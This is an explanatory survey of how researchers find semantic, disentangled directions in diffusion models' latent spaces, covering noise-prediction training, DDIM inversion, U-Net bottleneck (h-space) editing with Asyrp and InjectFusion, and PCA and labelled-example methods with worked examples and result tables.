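# Interpreting the latent spaces of diffusion models: semantic directions, disentangled factors and Riemannian geometry

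## Diffusion models and the places where their latent variables sit

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates images, sounds, videos or molecular structures by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which turn text into pictures, are well-known examples. Every diffusion model has latent variables, which are quantities the network uses to compute the output but which do not appear in it. Interpreting them means finding which variables, or combinations of variables, correspond to something a person could name, such as the age of a face or the direction it faces.

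Some researchers search a trained model for directions, meaning fixed changes to a latent variable, that alter one attribute of the output. Others train new models whose latent variables keep the factors separate. A third group uses Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to measure the distance between two latent variables by how much the picture changes along the path between them. All three approaches require choosing which latent variable to study. Earlier image generators had one compact code per picture, but a diffusion model has about half a dozen variables that could serve as that code, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

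### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Most later work builds on the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. Write x_0 for a clean image, treated as a long list of pixel values, and n for an equally long list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The noisy sample at step t is a weighted mix of the two:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · n

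The number α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last step, T. (Ho and colleagues write it with a bar, which many later papers drop.) In the 1,000-step schedule Ho and colleagues used, the image has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. By step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so x_T is practically pure noise.

Each training iteration draws an image, a step number t and some noise n, and combines them by the formula to give x_t. A neural network, the denoiser, takes x_t and t as input and outputs ε_θ(x_t, t), an estimate of n. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs, this squared error gave a Fréchet Inception Distance of 3.17, against 13.51 for the full likelihood bound that it simplifies (the measure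 compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better). Nothing in this procedure refers to age, pose or any other attribute, so if the network's latent variables turn out to be organised by meaning, that organisation is a by-product of predicting noise.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, because one can solve the mixing formula for x_0:

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

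At high noise levels P_t is a blur. A network that minimises squared error does best by giving the average of all the answers compatible with its input, so P_t approximates the average of all clean images that could have led to x_t, each weighted by its probability. Tweedie's formula, an older result from statistics, expresses that average in another way:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + (1 − α_t) · ∇log p_t(x_t)) / √α_t

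Here p_t is the probability density of noisy samples at step t. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇log p_t(x_t), is called the score and points in the direction in which the density increases fastest from x_t. Setting the two expressions equal gives ε_θ(x_t, t) ≈ −√(1 − α_t) · ∇log p_t(x_t), so the denoiser's output is approximately the score multiplied by a known factor. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, found the same link through the training loss. They showed that the loss of Ho and colleagues is a weighted sum of score-matching losses, and that with enough data and model capacity its optimum is the true score.

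Suppose, for example, that the dataset holds just two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, equally common. Tweedie's formula gives the estimate of the clean image as tanh(√α_t · x_t / (1 − α_t)). For a noisy value of 0.5 at step 500, the estimate is about 0.15, a grey that is not in the data. For the same noisy value late in denoising, where α_t is 0.9, the estimate is above 0.999. The estimate depends on the noise level as well as the noisy value, which is one reason why a claim about a diffusion model's latent variables has to include the step.

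### Sampling, and running it backwards

To make a picture, one draws x_T at random and works down to x_0. Ho and colleagues add a little fresh noise at every step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also supports a version without fresh noise, known as DDIM:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

This is the mixing formula at the next lower noise level, with the network's estimates in place of the true image and noise. The first term is the predicted image. The second, which the paper calls the "direction pointing to x_t", adds back a smaller amount of the estimated noise. This split is useful for editing because one can change the predicted image without changing the second term.

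DDIM produces images in 20 to 100 steps that are comparable in quality to those made in 1,000. Its main advantage for interpretation is that the starting noise x_T fully determines the denoising trajectory, the sequence of noisy samples that ends in the image.

Researchers can also run a deterministic step in reverse to obtain latent variables for a photograph that the model did not make. DDIM inversion starts from the clean image and adds predicted noise instead of random noise. At each step it computes P and ε from x_{t−1} and sets x_t ≈ √α_t · P + √(1 − α_t) · ε. An exact inversion would compute both from x_t, which is not yet known. Using x_{t−1} instead introduces little error when neighbouring samples are close together, so more steps give a more accurate result. In the DDIM paper, Song and colleagues encoded and decoded the CIFAR-10 test images and measured the mean squared error of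 the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. A typical value was thus off by about 12% of the full range with 10 steps and about 1% with 1,000.

### Inside the denoiser

For the denoiser Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it again. The grid loses resolution on the way down and gains channels, the numbers stored at each grid point. The narrowest layer is the bottleneck, and its activations at step t go by the name h_t. Skip connections carry the activations of each layer on the way down straight across to the layer of the same size on the way up. In outline, with some sizes left out:

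```
x_t and t                                   predicted noise
    |                                              ^
 256 x 256  ------------ skip ------------->  256 x 256
    |                                              ^
  64 x 64   ------------ skip ------------->   64 x 64
    |                                              ^
  16 x 16   ------------ skip ------------->   16 x 16
    |                                              ^
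    +----------->  8 x 8 bottleneck, h_t  ---------+
```

The network uses the same weights at every step and takes the step number as an extra input. Its skip connections make it harder to interpret the bottleneck as a summary of the picture. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that the output depends on x_t as well as on h_t, because fine detail can pass through the skip connections and bypass the bottleneck.

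Many newer systems replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. Lu (2026), a textbook on generative models, covers both architectures and uses Stable Diffusion 3 as a case study. A diffusion transformer cuts the noisy sample into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Every block keeps the same number of vectors at the same width, so the network has no narrow middle, and researchers studying its activations have to choose a layer by some other criterion.

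### The precedent of GANs

The expectation that directions in latent space should have meanings comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which turn one random vector z, typically a few hundred numbers long, into an image in a single pass. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces and scored them with a classifier for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, a flat boundary in the latent space separated the faces that had it from those that did not. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found directions without using labels. Because the distribution of z looks the same in every direction, they used a slightly later layer, where the network has already reshaped the noise. There they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most. In a model of cats,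 randomising the first eight of 512 principal coordinates changed the pose and camera angle but kept the animal's appearance, whereas randomising eight arbitrary coordinates changed almost nothing. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, later found that GANSpace edits could be highly entangled, and that independent component analysis separated them better.

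### Four terms

Work on diffusion models adopted the vocabulary of these studies. A semantic direction is a vector that changes a nameable attribute of the output when added to a latent variable z. Shen and colleagues use the vector n perpendicular to the boundary for an attribute such as eyeglasses. As s grows, the face generated from z + s·n gains glasses.

A direction is disentangled if it changes one factor and leaves the others unchanged. The second principal component of the GANSpace face model was entangled because it turned the head and shifted the apparent gender together. Shen and colleagues partly fix this problem by subtracting from one direction its projection onto another. If (0.8, 0.6) makes a face older and (0, 1) adds glasses, the projection is (0, 0.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, 0), which ages the face without moving it towards the glasses boundary. This method only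 covers attributes that someone has chosen to hold fixed. When Härkönen and colleagues made a car sportier, the background, which nobody had thought to hold fixed, turned into open road.

The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its partial derivatives, and it describes how small changes in the input alter the output. If a two-pixel picture is computed from two latent numbers u and v, with the first pixel equal to 2u + v and the second to u + 2v, the Jacobian has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This Jacobian is the same at every input, but a neural network's Jacobian differs from point to point, so it describes the network only near the input where it is calculated.

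The singular vectors of a matrix are orthogonal input directions and their matching output directions, ranked by how much the matrix stretches each input. In the two-pixel picture, a step of length 1 with u and v rising equally moves the output by 3 and brightens both pixels. A step of the same length with u rising and v falling moves the output by 1, brightening one pixel and darkening the other. The singular vectors here correspond to brightness and contrast, each of which combines u and v. The ranking reflects only the size of the change, so one has to look at pictures to establish whether the top directions of a real denoiser mean anything to a person.

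### Candidates for the latent space

*ColorwAI* (2024), a study of generated textile colours, described whether diffusion models have a suitable semantic latent space as still under discussion. The question is difficult partly because "semantic latent space" can refer to several things.

The starting noise x_T is the closest analogue of a GAN's z. With DDIM, it completely determines the image. Song and colleagues found that images made from the same x_T in 20 steps and in 1,000 shared most high-level features, and that blending two starting noises gave sensible intermediate images. They took x_T to be an informative encoding. However, *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) repeats a finding from 2022 that DDIM codes reconstruct an image accurately but lack high-level semantics and do not interpolate smoothly. Some of this disagreement may arise because the DDIM paper blended freshly drawn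 noise, while the later criticism concerns codes for existing images. x_T also has as many numbers as the image, so it compresses nothing, and it has the same lack of preferred directions that led Härkönen and colleagues to look in a GAN's internal layers instead of in z.

How much x_T determines the final image also depends on the sampler. If each step adds fresh noise, as in the original method, the image is almost independent of x_T, a property that *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) calls memorylessness. Even with deterministic sampling, x_T reveals little about a particular network. The noising process has no trainable parts, so, as Song and colleagues observe in their paper on score-based models, the data distribution alone determines each image's x_T if the scores are estimated perfectly. Two ideal denoisers would therefore assign the same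 x_T to a photograph even if they were built very differently.

The noisy samples x_t further along the trajectory are a second option. If the remaining steps are deterministic, each x_t determines the final image. If they are random, later samples determine more of the image, until only fine detail is left to chance. Using x_t therefore requires choosing t, which Karczewski and colleagues avoid by treating the pair (x_t, t) as a point in one larger space.

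Bottleneck activations have attracted the most attention since Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, named them h-space and edited images by changing them. Unlike x_T, they are specific to the particular network. To test how much of the image they determine, Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two samples at every step while holding the starting noise and all later noise constant. High-level content such as gender swapped too, but the backgrounds stayed, so h-space does not fully determine the image. H-space can also be larger than the image, because it includes the activations at all timesteps. A bottleneck of 8 × 8 points with 512 channels holds 32,768 numbers at each step, a sixth of the 196,608 in a 256 × 256 colour image, but over 50 steps the total is about 1.6 million, eight times as many as in the image.

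In models that take a prompt, researchers can also look for meaningful directions in the text embedding, the list of vectors that a language encoder produces from the prompt. The embedding specifies what the prompt mentions and the noise determines the rest, so one prompt can produce many different images. The encoder is usually a separate network from the denoiser, so a meaningful direction in the embedding may reflect how the encoder represents language more than how the denoiser represents images.

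In latent diffusion, "latent" refers to a different variable, a compressed code for the image. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that encode a picture and decode it back, produces this code, and the whole diffusion process runs on it, mainly to save computation. Early versions of Stable Diffusion turn a 512 × 512 picture into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per point, 48 times fewer than the original. The clean code determines the picture except for small decoding errors. Each number is still tied to a location in the picture, however, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, judge the code's directions less aligned with meanings than those of GANs. Everything described so far also appears in these models, with x_t now standing for a noisy code. For example, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) steers artistic style through the U-Net bottleneck of a latent diffusion model.

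Finally, researchers can add the compact code that diffusion models lack. Preechakul (2022), in *Diffusion Autoencoders Toward a Meaningful and Decodable Representation*, trains an encoder together with the denoiser, so that a short learned vector carries the high-level content and x_T supplies the remaining detail. The encoder provides no way to sample new codes, so generating from scratch requires a second diffusion model fitted to the codes. Because the code is learned as part of a new system, it does not help interpret existing models.

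## The U-Net bottleneck as a space of editable attributes

Kwon and colleagues changed the bottleneck activations h_t to edit photographs with a diffusion model without retraining it. Earlier work had found that adjusting the starting noise x_T until the output matches a text description distorts the picture or changes the wrong thing. *GeoNaviDiff* (October 2026) builds on their method, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp).

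### The asymmetric reverse process

Suppose the task is to make the person in a photograph smile. Asyrp first runs DDIM inversion to obtain the x_T from which the model would regenerate the photograph, and then samples back down from there. At each step in the early part of sampling, the denoiser runs twice on the same noisy sample. The first run is normal and gives a noise estimate ε. In the second run, Asyrp adds a shift Δh_t to the bottleneck activations, which gives a different estimate, ε′. The next noisy sample uses both:

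x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(ε′) + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

This is the ordinary DDIM step, except that the edit enters only the predicted image, which is why the process is "asymmetric".

Kwon and colleagues argued that an edit to both terms would cancel itself. Call the difference between the two estimates Δε. A higher noise estimate lowers the predicted image, because P_t subtracts the noise, but it also raises the amount of noise added back. The net change in x_{t−1} is

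Δε · (√(1 − α_t − β_t) − √(1 − α_t)) / √(1 − β_t)

where β_t = 1 − α_t/α_{t−1} is the noise that a single step contributes. If β_t is tiny, the two square roots are almost equal and the change is negligible. As a check, Kwon and colleagues added random noise to both terms, and the output looked the same as the unedited reconstruction.

The cancellation is less complete when the steps are larger. On the usual 1,000-step schedule, the net change at step 500 is about 0.005 times Δε, compared with 0.96 times Δε if only the predicted image shifts. But people often sample in far fewer steps; *CASL* (2026), for example, re-implements Asyrp with 50. Each step is then 20 times as long, and the two figures become about 0.11 and 1.06, so roughly a tenth of the edit remains. The theorem also covers only one step, and small changes in a consistent direction can add up over many.

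This may help explain why Haas and colleagues could edit images without the asymmetry. They added Δh_t to both terms and got the same kinds of edit, only weaker. When they increased the scale of the shift, the pictures were very similar to Asyrp's, and each step needed one run of the denoiser instead of two. Their sampler normally adds fresh noise at each step, which shrinks the second term and makes the cancellation even less complete. The comparison is by eye and only on faces, but it suggests that edits in h-space don't require the asymmetry, which only amplifies them.

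### Learning the shift

To find a Δh_t that means "smiling", Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and captions into vectors in one shared space. They took two captions, "face" and "smiling face", and called the difference between their vectors ΔT. The corresponding difference for images, ΔI, is between the CLIP vectors of the predicted clean image with and without the shift. Training minimises

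L = λ_CLIP · (1 − ΔI·ΔT / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)) + λ_recon · |P_edit − P_source|

The first part is zero when the image and the caption move in exactly the same direction in CLIP's space. The second part penalises differences between the edited and unedited predictions, to keep the edit from altering the rest of the image. For a smile, the weights on the two parts were 0.8 and about 2.7.

Optimising a separate shift for every step was slow and sensitive to the learning rate, so Kwon and colleagues used a small network, f_t, for nearly all their experiments. This two-layer network takes h_t and the step number and outputs Δh_t. Training it on 1,000 images with 40 sampling steps took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. For a 1,000-step run, they multiplied its output by 40/1,000, which keeps the total shift the same.

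Because f_t can compute a different shift for each image, it could produce convincing smiles even if h-space had no single smile direction. Testing for one requires separate experiments that apply the same shift to different images.

### Three phases of sampling

Asyrp applies the shift only from step T down to a step called t_edit, aiming to stop once the predicted image contains nearly all the visible attributes of the original. Kwon and colleagues set t_edit where the perceptual distance between the two images, measured by a learned metric called LPIPS, falls to 0.33. They lower this threshold for edits that need a larger change, which lengthens the editing phase. The size of the reduction depends on the distance between the captions for the original and edited images in CLIP's embedding space. The value of t_edit is 513 for a smile and 321 for turning a photograph into a self-portrait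 by Frida Kahlo.

The sampler then runs ordinary DDIM with no shift. In the last phase, which starts at step 167 for their face model, it adds fresh random noise at each step. DDIM reconstructions tend to look slightly noisy when enlarged, and the fresh noise improves fine detail but can change little else by this stage. Kwon and colleagues attribute most of the quality loss in their edited images to DDIM rather than to the edit. They chose the thresholds by trial, but the same rules worked on all five datasets.

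### Evidence for the claimed properties

The five datasets were CelebA-HQ (faces), LSUN-church, LSUN-bedroom, AFHQ-dog and METFACES (portraits from art). The models were official pretrained ones, covering three U-Net designs. Some edits went well outside the training data, turning churches into department stores and factories, and photographed faces into Pixar characters.

Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare Asyrp's results with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each attribute. Overall, Asyrp was favoured in 94.9% of choices for smiling and sad faces, 63.1% for Pixar and Neanderthal faces, and 76.8% for churches. Asyrp also scored higher on how well the change in the image matched the change in caption (0.921 against 0.813 for smiling), but its training maximises this same quantity. DiffusionCLIP was better at keeping regions such as the hair and mouth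 in place for all five facial edits in the comparison. Kwon and colleagues reply that some edits should move these regions.

These figures measure the quality of the edits. The evidence for the properties of h-space itself is mostly a set of example pictures:

- **The same shift works on different images.** They optimised Δh_t to make one face smile and added it to other faces, which smiled too. An equivalent shift to the denoiser's output, ε, distorted the other faces. Averaging the shifts for 20 images and using the average gave almost the same results as the individual shifts.
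- **The effect scales.** Multiplying a smile shift by a larger number gave a bigger smile. A negative multiple took the smile away, even though f_t had never had training in that direction.
- **Shifts add up.** Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced faces with all three attributes.
- **The shift is similar at different timesteps.** Replacing the separate shifts with their average over the editing phase gave similar pictures, with occasional small differences in things like hair.

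In a robustness test, random shifts as large as the smile shift left the image realistic and mostly unchanged, and shifts three times as large produced varied but still realistic changes. Random changes to ε badly damaged the image.

Haas and colleagues provide some independent support for the first two properties. They subtracted the bottleneck activations of a non-smiling person from those of a smiling one, multiplied the difference by 1/5, and added it to a third person, who then smiled. (The same arithmetic is the starting point for finding directions from labelled examples or without any labels.)

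The last property is the weakest. The distance between the individual shifts and their average grows as sampling proceeds, and Kwon and colleagues conjecture that h-space becomes less consistent towards the end. The averaged and individual shifts differed more for edits such as Pixar, which need a longer editing phase. *SCALEX* (2025), which matches h-space directions to text prompts, describes its directions as stable across timesteps and random seeds.

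The first property also seems to depend on the training images being alike. In a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, h-space did not divide neatly by class. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different latents, so Kwon and colleagues had to gather similar pictures before learning an edit. Faces in CelebA-HQ are cropped and aligned the same way, which may make a shared direction much easier to find.

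Kwon and colleagues also trained f_t on the other layers, but the bottleneck worked better. Layers well before the bottleneck had hardly any visible effect. The two next to it could produce the edit but were hard to tune, and later ones caused severe artefacts. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) suggests that the bottleneck may work better because each downsampling convolution tends to reduce the noise in the features, so mostly semantic content remains by that point.

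### What bypasses the bottleneck

A direction that adds a smile reveals little about what else h_t contains. Haas and colleagues' swap experiment is more informative because gender moved with h_t while the backgrounds stayed. After a swap, the skip features still come from the current noisy sample, so whatever they carry remains in the image.

*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) measured how much a diffusion model with an added image encoder relies on its skip features, using a dataset of simple rendered shapes. Setting the skip features to zero made reconstruction much worse across ten training runs and had mixed effects on how well the model separated factors such as shape and colour.

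Jeong, Kwon and Uh, who introduced h-space, ran a similar swap on real photographs in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*. They inverted two images, then regenerated the first using the second's bottleneck activations. The output showed the person from the second image with the colours and background of the first, but it was severely distorted.

Their explanation starts from a correlation between the norms (the lengths of the activation vectors) of h_t and g_t, the skip features that join it. Within a single image's generation, the correlation was roughly 0.3 or more, and considerably higher near the start of sampling. When h_t came from one image and g_t from another, it was about zero. The later layers have learned to process matching pairs, so a swap gives them combinations that rarely or never occurred in training.

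To mix two images without breaking the correlation, Jeong and colleagues rescale the second image's activations to the norm of the first and then use spherical interpolation, or slerp, which treats the two as points on a sphere and moves along the arc between them. Take two vectors of length 10 at right angles. Their sum has length 14.1 and their average has length 7.1, but every point on the arc has length 10. Slerp thus changes the direction of h_t and leaves its norm as the skip features "expect" it. The method, InjectFusion, does this gradually during the early part of sampling. On 5,000 pairs of CelebA-HQ images, the three ways of mixing compared as follows:

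| How the activations were mixed | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Similarity to the injected person's face (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 49.94 | 0.358 |
| Straight-line interpolation | 36.89 | 0.404 |
| Slerp | 32.09 | 0.439 |

These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. A correlation of 0.3 means that one norm accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Slerp also does not match the directions of h_t and g_t, which could easily matter more than their lengths. Image quality still drops when the second image's share exceeds about 0.6, so some mismatch evidently remains.

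Jeong and colleagues partly correct this mismatch by also adjusting the noisy sample. They estimate a change to x_t that would make the ordinary denoiser predict roughly the image that the injection produced, then take a normal step from the adjusted sample. The bottleneck and skip features in that step match because they come from the same input. The correction restored details of the original image, such as make-up and hair colour, but made the result resemble the injected face somewhat less.

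They also asked 50 people which of the two source images each feature of the mixed face came from. People attributed the glasses to the injected image in 94% of answers, the jaw line in 75%, the nose in 72% and the expression in 63%. They attributed hair colour to the original image in 96% of answers, skin colour in 94% and make-up in 91%. The division is therefore closer to shape versus colour than to person versus background. It also depends on the training data. For bedrooms, the bottleneck carried the layout of the room, including the position of the bed.

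### Text-to-image models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that take no prompt and generate one type of image. The evidence from Stable Diffusion is less clear. Jeong and colleagues found that InjectFusion worked "somewhat similarly" there, but Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) reported in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* that swapping h_t had an "almost imperceptible effect" on the final image. They generated two images from the same starting noise with different prompts, then inserted activations from one into the other. Swapping skip connections a little further from the bottleneck had a much larger effect. Two of them together determined the output's spatial structure, so an elephant's outline and its savannah could be combined with a zebra's stripes and colours.

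The prompt is one possible reason for the difference. In a face model, the denoiser receives only x_t and the step number. Stable Diffusion also feeds the text embedding into many layers, including those after the bottleneck, so the prompt can still steer the image towards its original content after a swap. Nobody seems to have isolated this effect. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) reports a related result, in which blending bottleneck features from retrieved pictures into a one-step image generator improved the match to the prompt only modestly.

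The bottleneck's role also varies between text-to-image models. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, describes the same kind of swap at every layer of several models. The most influential layers were late in the downward path in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, at the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the upward path in Kandinsky, so a result about h-space in one of these models is weak evidence about the others.

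Even so, a learned shift can have a large effect in Stable Diffusion. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* trains a network like f_t on 500 to 1,800 works by one artist, using the ordinary noise-prediction loss instead of CLIP. Adding the network's output to the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4 repaints photographs in the artist's style, and separately trained versions work on 2.1 and XL. By contrast, Kwon and colleagues say Asyrp seldom changes overall style. The large effect of a learned shift need not contradict the weak effect of swapping, because an optimised shift can push the activations further than a swap with another ordinary image would.

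To justify working in h-space, the same paper plotted the bottleneck activations of 500 works each by Van Gogh and Monet. It used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. The two artists' works formed separate clusters at t = 0, 10, 25 and 50. If these are steps on the usual 1,000-step scale, the noise is light even at t = 50, where the image has more than four times the weight of the noise, and the plots cover none of the noisier range in which Asyrp makes its edits. The plots also show only h-space, so another layer might separate the artists just as well.

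Separate clusters also don't establish that h-space represents style in particular, since the two painters differ in subject as well as brushwork. The paper includes a failure case that shows how this can affect editing. Nicholas Roerich painted mostly mountains, and when the researchers applied the shift learned from his work to a photograph of a field with trees, mountain-like shapes appeared in the result.

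## Finding directions with principal components and labelled examples

Asyrp requires someone to name an attribute and train a network to produce it. Haas and colleagues looked for simpler ways to find directions in h-space. One method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to randomly generated images and needs no labels, although a person still has to look at the resulting directions to name them. Another averages the differences between images that have an attribute and images that lack it.

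### Principal components of the bottleneck

The unlabelled method adapts GANSpace to h-space. Haas and colleagues used a denoiser for 256 × 256 faces. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate n images from random noise and save each image's bottleneck activations at every timestep.
2. At each timestep separately, flatten each image's activations into a list of 32,768 numbers and compute the principal components of the n lists.
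3. Join the j-th component from every timestep into one direction, v_j.
4. To edit an image, generate it again while adding γ · v_j to its activations, where γ sets the strength.

The lists for all the images may not fit in memory at once, so they used incremental PCA, which updates the components as batches of data arrive.

Step 3 assumes that the j-th component represents the same attribute at every timestep, but PCA does not guarantee this. PCA ranks components by variance, so two components with similar variances can swap places between timesteps. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, because a component and its negative lie along the same line. If the pose component turned the head left at half the timesteps and right at the others, the edits would largely cancel.

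Haas and colleagues give no rule for matching order or sign. Common software sets the sign by a convention, such as making the largest coefficient positive, which works as long as the component changes slowly between timesteps. The same n images appear at every timestep, so a safer method would be to score each image on each component, pair the components whose scores correlate most strongly at neighbouring timesteps, and flip the sign of one component in any pair with a negative correlation.

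The method still produced smooth, recognisable edits, so the leading components probably match over much of the process. However, a component can remain meaningful while its meaning changes between timesteps. In *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024), which looks for directions that affect one region of an image, the first component was meaningful at various timesteps, but the edits for the eye region included both eye colour and gaze.

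On faces, Haas and colleagues found components for pose, gender, age and smile. Most changed the image globally. The smile component was the only one they saw that affected just one part of the face, and none closed the eyes. They found local changes like these by analysing single images with the denoiser's Jacobian. For models of churches and bedrooms, the first five components also changed the images, but the changes were harder to interpret. They suggest that the method works best on aligned data such as faces. Aligned faces, unlike bedrooms, share a common layout. A given grid point nearly always covers the same part of the face, so a fixed pattern of changes over the grid can have a consistent meaning.

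They also compared the two leading components with random directions of the same length. As in Kwon and colleagues' robustness test, random directions barely changed the image at the scale that worked for the components, but here larger steps quickly degraded it. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat because, in a space of 32,768 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a projection of only about 1/181 onto any particular direction, such as the one for smiling. The comparison shows that a few directions matter much more than the rest, but not that each principal component matches an attribute. A harder test would compare the components with random mixtures of the top 20 or so, which might change the image just as much.

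### Why principal components mix attributes

PCA finds directions of high variance that are uncorrelated with each other. Attributes in real data are often correlated, and when they are, these directions can't each match a single attribute.

Suppose that h-space had just two dimensions, one for age and one for glasses, each with a variance of 1. If older people wear glasses more often, so that the correlation is 0.6, the covariance matrix has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Its principal components are:

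- (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.6, which makes a person older and adds glasses
- (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.4, which makes a person older and removes glasses

Neither component matches the direction for age or the direction for glasses, although the space contains both. Collecting more images would not change this, because these are the exact components for the whole population.

PCA recovers the two attributes only if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along perpendicular directions. If they are uncorrelated but have equal variances, the cloud of points is circular and PCA can't single out one pair of perpendicular directions. If age had a variance of 4 but the correlation stayed at 0.6, the leading component would be about (0.94, 0.33), which is mostly age with some glasses.

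*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) applies PCA to the weights of many diffusion models customised to different people. Each of the first three components mixes identity attributes such as age, gender and facial hair. Classifiers trained on the first 1,000 components gave much cleaner directions for editing. Together, the components contained the information about each attribute, but finding the right combination required labels.

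### Directions from labelled examples

The labelled method of Haas and colleagues starts with n pairs of generated images, one of each pair with the attribute and one without. If q⁺ and q⁻ are their latent variables, the direction is the mean difference:

v = (1/n) · Σ (q⁺ − q⁻)

The two people in a pair usually differ in many other ways, such as identity and hairstyle. These differences point in varying directions, so their contribution to the average over n pairs shrinks roughly as 1/√n, while the attribute difference shared by all the pairs remains.

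The same formula works with the starting noise x_T in place of the bottleneck activations. Haas and colleagues compared the two for smiling, using DDIM and between 1 and 200 labelled examples. The h-space direction settled after a few examples, whereas the x_T direction needed more than 200 for a similar result. The comparison was visual and covered one attribute, but the gap is large. One would expect such a gap if a smile accounts for a much smaller share of the variation in x_T, where nearly everything else is independent noise.

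To avoid labelling by hand, they scored generated faces with a classifier for 40 attributes and a separate network for head pose, then took the highest- and lowest-scoring images as examples. The resulting directions controlled yaw, smile, gender, glasses and age, and several could be added together. They also inverted real photographs of 100 people, each with a neutral face and with strong expressions such as happiness and surprise. The mean differences between the neutral and expressive images produced those expressions in generated faces. This dataset is especially suitable because each person appears with and without the expression, so identity can cancel within each pair.

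Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, tested labelled directions on more varied images. They add a little noise to labelled images and record the activations just before the bottleneck, which takes one run of the denoiser per image. They then fit a predictor that separates the target class from the rest, instead of taking a mean difference. They find the activation changes that affect the predictor's output most, and refit it with more weight on those changes. The final direction combines up to five of these, using the labels to set their signs, which are otherwise arbitrary. On CIFAR-10, a classifier recognised the requested class in 94.8% of images steered this way.

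They also tried four ImageNet classes, adding a correction to the predicted image early in sampling. The average accuracy was 75.8%, but it was only 30.5% for the kuvasz, a white dog breed. Most of the images steered towards the kuvasz showed similar large, light-coloured dogs. Kwon and colleagues had found that ImageNet classes did not form neat groups in h-space, so the success of one fixed direction per class is notable, although this study used a different layer and a different method of finding the direction.

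### Removing unwanted attributes

Correlated attributes are still a problem with labelled examples. In the two-dimensional example, people with glasses are also older on average, so the mean difference for glasses is proportional to (0.6, 1). Adding it gives a person glasses but also makes them look older.

Haas and colleagues remove the unwanted part with the projection that Shen and colleagues had used for GANs. To remove several attributes from a direction v₀ at once, they put the unwanted directions in the columns of a matrix V and compute

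v = [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ] · v₀

This gives the part of v₀ that is perpendicular to all the unwanted directions. Subtracting its projection onto each unwanted direction one at a time would not generally do so, because those directions may not be perpendicular to each other.

To test the method, they edited 100 random faces with each direction, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to measure the change in five attributes. For hats, CLIP compared each image with the captions "A person wearing a hat" and "A person". Each cell in the table below gives the mean effect before and after projection.

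| Direction applied | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
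| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

Before projection, the directions for smiling, glasses and hats each changed some other attribute more than their own. The glasses direction changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. After projection, every direction changed its own attribute the most.

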